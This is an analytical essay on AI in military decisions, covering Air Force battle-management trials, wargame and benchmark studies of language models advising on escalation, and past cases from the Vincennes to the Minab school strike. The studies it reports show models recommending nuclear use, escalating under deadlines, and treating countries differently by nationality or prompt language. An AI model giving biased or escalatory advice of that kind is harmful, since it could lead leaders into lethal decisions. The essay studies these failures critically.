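In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas to test programs that help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The trials were called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, DASH-2, six company teams and one military team watched crews match weapons to targets without AI and had two weeks to build programs that could help.

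*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025), the Pentagon's own account, reports that the programs answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, gave reporters a more modest comparison, in which crews drew up three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools drew up ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were still about 400 times faster per plan, as Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

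But Claude said that not all the machines' plans were viable, and that the mistakes were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer would have to know the weapon and check the forecast to see the problem.

The Department of War nevertheless described the programs as about as accurate as humans. Both accounts can be true, because human crews also produce plans that wouldn't work.

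A small flaw in a program can spoil many plans at once. In one case at DASH-2, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault explained more than two-thirds of the failures. If that program had produced 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would have been invalid, more than 1,200 of them because of that fault. An officer who forgets about clouds usually spoils only the plan he is working on, but the program's developers could correct every plan the fault affected with one change.

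Claude blamed these errors on the two-week development period, which left too little time to build in checks, and he expected later versions to do better. The speed of the answers didn't cause the errors, because a program that ignores clouds would still ignore them if it took eight minutes instead of eight seconds.

The next trial, DASH-3, gives some support to that prediction. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with programs from seven teams on more complicated plans, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling, surveillance and cyber support. Henley reports that the programs could produce plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best program's plans were viable. Human crews typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable. The time saving is almost the same as in the port example, and the faster plans were also much better.

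### What "97% viable" means

The DASH-3 figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team in charge of the trial. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, does not say who judged whether the plans were viable, what standard the judges used, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Judges who knew this could have favoured either side.

The comparison is also between the best machine and typical humans. Suppose the seven teams' programs averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best of the seven would probably score about 96%. If seven human crews averaged 48% with the same spread, the best would probably score about 64%. The machine would still be far ahead, but by 32 points instead of 48. A commander who buys a program after a competition can reasonably expect to get one close to the best, though its score will probably drop a little on new problems.

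Weather, the subject of Claude's example, hardly featured in the trial. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so the people running the trial announced its effects themselves, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Henley reports that Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. That is encouraging, but the trial wasn't a thorough test of whether the programs could account for weather.

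Even if a program is right 97% of the time, a list of ten plans will contain at least one bad plan about 26% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Someone still has to check the plans to find any bad ones, which can use up all the time the program saved.

Finally, the published results cover the plans that were produced, not the decisions people made with them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on. Her crew may have improved those plans or made them worse. Given what Vaccaro and colleagues found about people working with AI, nobody can assume that a crew using a program that scored 97% will make sound decisions 97% of the time.

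The Air Force has continued the series. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a trial in which a Space Force officer led a crew of Air Force battle managers, and researchers collected data on their workload. The officials Edwards quotes say a well-designed program can free people's attention for other things, but they give no new figures for how many plans were viable or how good the crews' final choices were.

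A plan is viable if a force could carry it out. A judge can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target without knowing whether the strike is a good idea. If 97% of the plans from the program at the port had been judged viable, the leader could be fairly confident that her gunners were able to fire warning shots where the program proposed, but she would know nothing more about whether they should.

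### Two early wargames

Early comparisons of language models with human advisers in political crises used models that are now obsolete. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a simulated crisis near Taiwan, in which small Chinese militia vessels had crowded around an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first move, the teams advised the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they recommended a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts playing the same game.

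Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between the experts and GPT-3.5 on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models therefore resembled the experts less. But the designers had made sure that no action was clearly best, so the newer models could have given either better or worse advice.

Other results were more clearly worrying. The president's instructions listed three priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation with China. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when it received these priorities, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last. The simulated advisers hardly argued, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who asked one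 of these models to simulate a debate between her advisers would have learned little about where they disagreed.

George Mason University adapted a similar scenario in December 2023. A committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 each managed the crisis, while university staff played China against both (Jaffer and Jones, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). The people threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through the Taiwan Strait. GPT-4's responses were more defensive and favored high-level talks.

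China backed down in the game against the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu as a step towards invading Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's obvious efforts to avoid a confrontation encouraged the attack. One game can't establish this, especially since the players on the Chinese side were Americans who had heard some of the human committee's discussions. The human committee had also decided not to defend the two islands, so China might have been able to take them from either opponent. But the game illustrates a problem with judging advice by how peaceful it is, because restraint can encourage an attack as well as prevent one.

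GPT-4 did better as a source of ideas. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human participants had considered. They said afterwards that they would often have adopted such suggestions from their staff or an AI assistant. This supports the hope that AI can widen a leader's options. However, GPT-4 also ignored some questions and kept its original priorities while the participants changed theirs.

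### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

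Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a score, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Returning to the starting position scored 0, and concessions had negative scores, down to −95 for complete surrender. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of an all-out nuclear strike at 850. Full-scale nuclear war scored 1,000.

Nine games were open-ended, and 12 had a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious. The median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it won six of eight. It reached full-scale nuclear war twice, after choosing levels of 725 and 950, but both times because the game randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

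The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended games, so this evidence about time pressure is less direct than it seems. The open-ended games included disputes about alliances and about a rising power. The games with deadlines included one in which a government was fighting for survival and one in which each side feared that the other would strike first. A model might escalate more in those situations even with unlimited turns. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects, but he thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would test this directly, and it would be far easier with models than with 214 experts.

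The deadlines limited the number of turns rather than making the models think faster, so a losing model could predict exactly when its defeat would become final. This is like telling the program at the port that the ships will arrive at one o'clock and the matter will then be settled. If Payne is right about the cause, mentioning the deadline could itself make the advice more aggressive, however long the program takes to answer.

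None of the models ever chose any of the game's eight concessions, even the minimal one. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. When models de-escalated, they used less force but gave nothing up. An adviser with this habit would probably not have suggested the private assurance about American missiles in Turkey that helped Kennedy end the Cuban missile crisis.

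But these models acted as leaders, not advisers. Leaders in the game had to choose an action each turn and could win by gaining territory. An adviser can present both a threat and a concession and explain the risks of each, and a person can reject both. Payne's results are therefore a reason to test whether AI advisers behave the same way, not proof that they do. He also had no human players, so he can't say whether people would have conceded more in the same game.

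### How goals and wording change the advice

Dustin League and William Dawson expected their own AI players to escalate as readily as Payne's. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, but staged nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Then the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

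This suggests that the goal mattered more than the balance of forces. Johnson offers a different explanation, that models escalate because so much writing about war describes escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't rule out either explanation. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu, so the freedom to invent a compromise might account for part of the difference.

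A leader could easily set a goal like Red's without noticing. If she asks the program how to keep the warships out of the port, rather than what to do about them, she has already ruled out letting them in. Her staff might challenge that goal before answering, but a program that replies in a minute may simply answer the question as asked.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as strategic advisers in a very artificial setting. They advised the only nuclear power in a board game. Its leaders expected to win, and its opponent couldn't retaliate. In one version, victory was already certain, so a nuclear strike would achieve almost nothing. GPT-5.2 still recommended one in all 30 English trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of English trials and in none when the same instructions were in Japanese.

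Touchent then told Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in a particular language. With English instructions, it recommended a strike 93% of the time when it wrote its analysis in English and 37% when it wrote in Japanese. In Japanese, it often mentioned the moral harm of a strike, which was absent from the instructions.

The only change behind the rise from 40% to 93% was an instruction to do all the reasoning in English, which made the model much more likely to strike. If that instruction led the model to reason more carefully, careful reasoning did not make it more restrained. A leader who gives her program ten minutes to reason instead of one therefore can't assume that its advice will be more cautious. However, Touchent kept the models' reasoning effort low to save money and did not test whether a higher setting would change the results.

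Wording can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), using part of a wargame from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models in the 2024 study had shown some form of escalation. In the 2025 test, a small model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

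| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| 50 words of research on escalation | Less than one point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Least random setting | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature, the setting in the fourth row, controls how often a model picks a less likely word. The eight countries took about six nuclear actions in total over ten games without any changes, and none with the instruction to consider de-escalation.

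These are large effects for such simple changes, and Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they used one small model, ran each version only ten times, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost every time, partly because of its restraint. An instruction to consider de-escalation might make a reckless adviser safer and a timid one useless, and the escalation score would improve in both cases.

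### Models as foreign-policy advisers

In two larger projects, researchers asked models directly for recommendations. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, built by the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, contains 400 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios and collected 66,473 answers. When the only options were to escalate or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. When a government chooses between such models, it partly determines how often its leaders will be advised to use force, and it may make that choice years before a crisis.

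The later project, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers in which a model recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

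The completed study does not support the much more alarming figure in an early account. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, two of the researchers wrote that DeepSeek, also from China, had recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
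|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country in a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country with a limited number of turns | Every game |
| Touchent | Help the only nuclear power in a board game to win | 93% to 100% of answers |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a game contains many choices while an answer contains one, and the settings also differed. But the gap is far too large for these differences to explain all of it. Whether GPT-5.2 is an aggressive adviser depends on who is asking, what they want and what the rules are. A government that tested it with multiple-choice questions could be badly surprised by what it recommended to a leader who was losing and running out of time.

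The models' advice also depended on which country was asking. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in the earlier benchmark recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China and Russia. In the nuclear scenarios, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations, at 10% of answers, and North Korea the most, at 31%. Some of these differences may be sensible. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser might treat it differently from a country that promises never to strike first. Without an answer key, Jensen and colleagues can't tell whether the differences reflect good judgment or prejudice.

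In November 2026 the writer Samuel Fitoussi asked five of the newest models to lead a country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by killing 1,000 of the enemy's. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This was one person's informal test of a single scenario, and the models were again acting as leaders rather than advisers. But a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that newer models can still change their choices when only a name changes.

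### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once.

A leader who asks the program only once will not see that its advice varies. Suppose the program at the port would recommend warning shots 60% of the time and letting the ships in 40% of the time. Either answer will come with a fluent explanation, and nothing on the screen will show her how likely the other was. If she asks five times, she has a 91% chance of seeing both recommendations.

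Speed is a clear advantage here. Five answers from the program take five minutes, while five independent recommendations from her staff would take 100 minutes if they worked on one at a time. If the answers disagree, she learns that the choice is close, at least for the program, and that she should hear the arguments for each option. The program could also run the question five times automatically and report how the answers split.

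Agreement among a program's repeated answers is less informative, because a program can make the same mistake every time. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, giving the same answer all five times for 72% of questions. It also more often recommended using nuclear weapons than any other model did, in 1.9% of its answers. The least random setting that Elbaum and Panter tried would make a program look more consistent without improving its judgment.

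Human advisers might not be more consistent. Nobody has yet tested a panel of experts on the same nuclear scenarios, but Jensen and colleagues expect they would disagree sharply. The multiple-choice format left out options a good adviser might suggest, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, usually proposing a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve.

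Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating its results as a ranking of which models are fit to advise on nuclear weapons. A government could follow all the paper's recommended testing practices and still not know whether a model was ready to give such advice.

### Which parts of the advice she can check

The recommendation to fire warning shots depends on the factual question about the escort, the prediction about the rival, a simple calculation, and a value judgment.

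| Question | How to check the answer | When she would know |
|---|---|---|
| Can the patrol boats reach the harbour mouth by 12:45? | Compare their distance with their speed | Almost at once |
| Are the warships escorting a merchant vessel? | Look at the radar track or phone the shipping company | Within minutes, if someone answers |
| Will the ships turn back after warning shots? | Fire them | After the decision |
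| Is keeping the ships out worth a higher risk of war? | None | Never |

The Air Force trials are good evidence that AI can answer questions like the one about the patrol boats quickly and well, probably better than a hurried crew. They provide almost no evidence about whether the warships would turn back. On that question, the simulated crises show only what models tend to choose, which changes with the goal, deadline, country and language.

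At the port, all four answers would reach the leader on the same screen, in the same confident prose. If she has seen the program calculate fuel and distances correctly many times, she may also trust its view of the rival's intentions, even though judging intentions is a different skill. A label such as "97% viable" could sway a cabinet, much as a note about extensive testing swayed the West Point cadets.

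Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning or crisis response until its makers have produced a safety case that others can audit. He thinks ordinary benchmarks can't supply that case, and that the best present use of open-ended wargames is to find out how AI advisers fail. Without such a case, a government could still spend the year before the port crisis looking for wording that makes the program recommend firing, but it could not ask the program to play through the crisis and then act on the result an hour later.

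Some political judgments could become easier to check. Ships from rival navies confront each other fairly often without a crisis, so a program could predict what the other captain will do in many minor incidents, and its owners could count how often it was right. A good record would justify some trust in its forecast about the warships, although a rival that backs down over fishing boats may not do so over a disputed port. However good the record, the leader would still have to decide how much risk of war the port is worth, so two leaders could accept the same forecast and choose differently without either making a mistake.

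## Decisions made in minutes with machine output: from USS Vincennes to the Iran war

People have died because of bad answers in real operations, whereas no lives depended on the answers in the Air Force trials or the simulated crises. Inquiries into several of the real cases recorded how long the crew had, what the machine showed and who checked it. The older cases involved radars and warning computers rather than AI advisers like the program at the port, but those machines had already cut the time it took to get an answer, so the cases still show how people used fast answers.

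### The airliner over the *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the flight's route. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its day. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the system's recordings that the plane had been climbing steadily, with its transponder sending a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and picking up speed.

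The idea that the plane was an F-14 arose when an operator queried its transponder and his equipment briefly showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the equipment was probably still pointed at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there. After that, some of the crew unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". One officer warned that the plane might be a commercial flight, and another crew member looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it.

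Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. He had told his superiors that he would fire if the plane came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited until it was about ten miles away. At the plane's speed, waiting gave him roughly another minute and a half, during which he heard the same wrong reports. Someone could have corrected them in seconds by reading the altitude twice, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not show it. A crew member had to find it on a small display and compare successive figures.

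The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from his combat system. Crew members misread or misreported the altitude Aegis showed, and Rogers trusted them. The case doesn't fit the definition of algorithm aversion, because Aegis did not advise him to hold fire and there is no sign that anyone saw the correct altitude and preferred a human opinion. If anything, the crew believed one machine reading too readily. In the same way, the colonel reading the screen to the leader at the port could get it wrong even if her program is right about the warships.

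Rogers also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Schelling's seagull example implies that a navy that has recently failed to fire on a real attacker will accept a greater risk of firing on something harmless.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Since the missiles would need only about half an hour to arrive, officers had to judge the warning within minutes. They checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a launch, and decided in about six minutes that the warning was false. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard. The warning came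 from test data that had entered the live warning computer.

A faster computer would only have displayed the test data sooner. The officers caught the error because they could check the sensors without going through the computer that had failed.

Stanislav Petrov had less information to work with. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because the missiles would still have been out of range. Within minutes, Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds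 for missile launches.

Petrov was right, but his decision had weaker grounds than the one in 1979. An attacker might have fired a few missiles first, for example to destroy command centres, and Petrov later put the chance that the warning was real at about even. Most of what is known about those minutes comes from his own account. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone, so he may not have been the last safeguard.

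### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify an incoming object and fire at it with very little human involvement. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The jet's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

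The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to headquarters or to the wider picture of what was in the air. They had trained to recognise threats but not to spot false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

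Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew had readied their launchers as a precaution, not intending to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. If so, the crew thought they could still decide whether to fire when they had already handed that decision to the system.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Their trust in it is much closer to automation bias than anything that happened on the *Vincennes*, though the crews were partly following their training.

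The board's figures also help explain why trusting the system was risky. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the system never missed a missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one only once in 20,000 flights. It would classify 99.995% of friendly flights correctly and still produce about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in five would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the system was extremely accurate would not know how often to doubt its instructions to fire.

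### How much faster Maven made targeting

The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war against Iran, handles far more of the targeting process than Aegis or Patriot did. It combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications on one screen. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it also helped officers rank targets and choose a unit and weapon to strike each one, and after a strike it could process damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes.

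Officials and people familiar with Maven have said that it cut hours or days of work to minutes, in reports that include the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven probably did speed up the work, but these accounts are not timed measurements. They also describe the work of staffs, not how long a commander thought before approving a strike.

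The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Officers could have had more than four minutes to check each target, because many people can review targets at the same time and some of the targets had been on lists for years. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Whether it is enough depends on what the person approving a target looks at.

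Checking the targets need not have taken much work. If looking at a recent satellite image and searching the internet took ten minutes per target, checking all 13,000 would have taken about 57 hours of work a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. Many targets would need far longer, and a mobile launcher might drive away in ten minutes. But a military that had saved hours on every list could have spent ten minutes checking each building that had stood in the same place for years.

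There was also reason to check Maven's reading of images. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The system may have improved a great deal since then. The figures also measure object recognition, which was not what went wrong in the war's best-known mistake.

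### The Minab school strike

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, roughly an hour after the bombing began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157, including 123 children.

The United States opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, an American official told Michigan Public (2026). The findings reached US Central Command, which ran the war, in April, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections.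 The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, so almost everything known about Maven's part comes from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | UN mission; preliminary US assessment | Strongly, though the administration has not directly accepted responsibility |
| The school building was the intended point of impact | UN mission | A formal finding, which the US government rejects |
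| The military's information about the site was out of date | Preliminary US assessment; several groups of unnamed sources | Well, because separate accounts agree |
| Maven recommended the site as a target | People involved in the Pentagon's review | An allegation until the Pentagon publishes |
| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | People involved in the Pentagon's review | An allegation until the Pentagon publishes |
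| Software ordered the strike or carried it out | None of these sources | No evidence |

According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the UN mission concluded that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly, because American forces aimed at the building without checking thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school. The mission cited civil society groups that considered poor verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the White House dismissed the mission's parent body as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Gabor Rona, a legal scholar who accepts much of the report, thinks it could have made a more convincing case (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

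Early accounts mostly ruled out AI as the cause of the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. The school stood on a former part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, which was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. But an analyst who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the site's label.

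Maven plays a larger part in the later account. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the Pentagon's review. The sources said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

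These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People could have left a wrong label in a database for years, and a program could then have put the site on a fresh list that looked like a new assessment. An officer who saw it there might have thought the records and the program independently agreed, when the program was only repeating the records. David Petraeus, the retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have had no reason to doubt the recommendation.

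The mistake is also hard to blame on a lack of time. Reviewers would normally have looked at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti, and could have asked for software to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether they did. One official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. The military therefore had many chances to catch the error before Maven sped up any part of the process.

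Speed could still have contributed. If drawing up the list had taken hours, someone might have opened the file and read the note, though nobody had in the years before. It matters more that the time Maven saved on the list did not go to specialists in preventing civilian harm, the people most likely to ask whether there were children inside. Bloomberg reported that these specialists did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

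AI might have prevented the strike if someone had told it to look for schools, and it might have found this one in seconds. A program told only to rank known military sites would pass the mistake on. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

American forces made errors of this kind before Maven could draw up such lists. Lawfare cites an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target, and argues that the department's practices are at fault whether or not it used AI. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to choosing targets. Both positions are reasonable,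 because a department with poor checks will make mistakes with or without AI, but only a step-by-step account could show whether AI made the mistaken strike on the school more likely.

### Twenty seconds or an independent examination

The dispute over Israel's use of AI in Gaza is about how well people checked targets once machines produced them faster. The anonymous officer who told +972 and Local Call that he spent 20 seconds on each target was reviewing people whom a program called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. He said this was just long enough to make sure the target was male. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the same reporting put the program's error rate at about 10%.

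The Israeli military denied this account in its response to the reporting in 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The military did not say how long such an examination took, so the two accounts only partly conflict. The rules could require an independent examination and officers under pressure could still spend only 20 seconds on it. The anonymous officers may also have described the worst period or unit. The Israeli military has an obvious interest in its own account, and outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the matter, such as when officers opened and approved each file.

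If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have worked. About ten of every 100 people on the list would be there by mistake, and an officer can't tell that a target is the wrong man by confirming that he is male. An officer would get through 100 names in 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, compared with 33 hours at 20 minutes each. The often-quoted rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day can't be combined with the 20 seconds to work out how many officers Israel would have needed, because it comes from the reporters' earlier article about a different system, the Gospel.

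### No sign that leaders asked AI about going to war

Maven and Lavender help people decide what to strike once a war has begun. President Trump's choice to join Israel in attacking Iran was a different kind of decision because he made it only once and could not look up the right answer in a database. Faster targeting might have influenced his choice indirectly, if commanders promised him quicker results, but no public evidence shows that it did.

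There is also no solid public evidence that Trump, or any other head of government, consulted an AI system about whether to start a war. The closest case is an experiment by Alex de Waal, a professor at Tufts University, in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have sent the president two days before the attack, using only material published by then. Claude took about four minutes. The memo put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10–15%, a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and a stalemate that strengthened hardliners at 35–45%. It also warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the situation to become clear.

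De Waal confirmed that all the sources predated the war, but he wrote the request after it had begun. He told Claude to assume that the attack would start with the assassination of Iran's supreme leader, so some hindsight was built into the question. He also says he doesn't know what advice Trump received or whether Trump took any notice of it. If Trump's staff had already given him the same warnings, a four-minute memo would only have saved them writing time.

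Leaders may be using chatbots without saying so. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, caused an outcry in 2025 when he said he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. His office said he did not share sensitive information with it, and there is no evidence that he asked it about the use of force.

### What separated the caught errors from the missed ones

The amount of time people had is a poor guide to whether they caught the error.

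| Case | Time available | Other evidence within reach | Did anyone use it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | About six minutes | Satellite and radar sites | Yes |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | What he knew about the system and about likely attacks | Yes |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Altitude readings on the ship's own displays | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Other air-defence units, with no direct link | No |
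| Minab, 2026 | Usually 24 to 48 hours for the last review | New satellite images, public listings | Apparently not |

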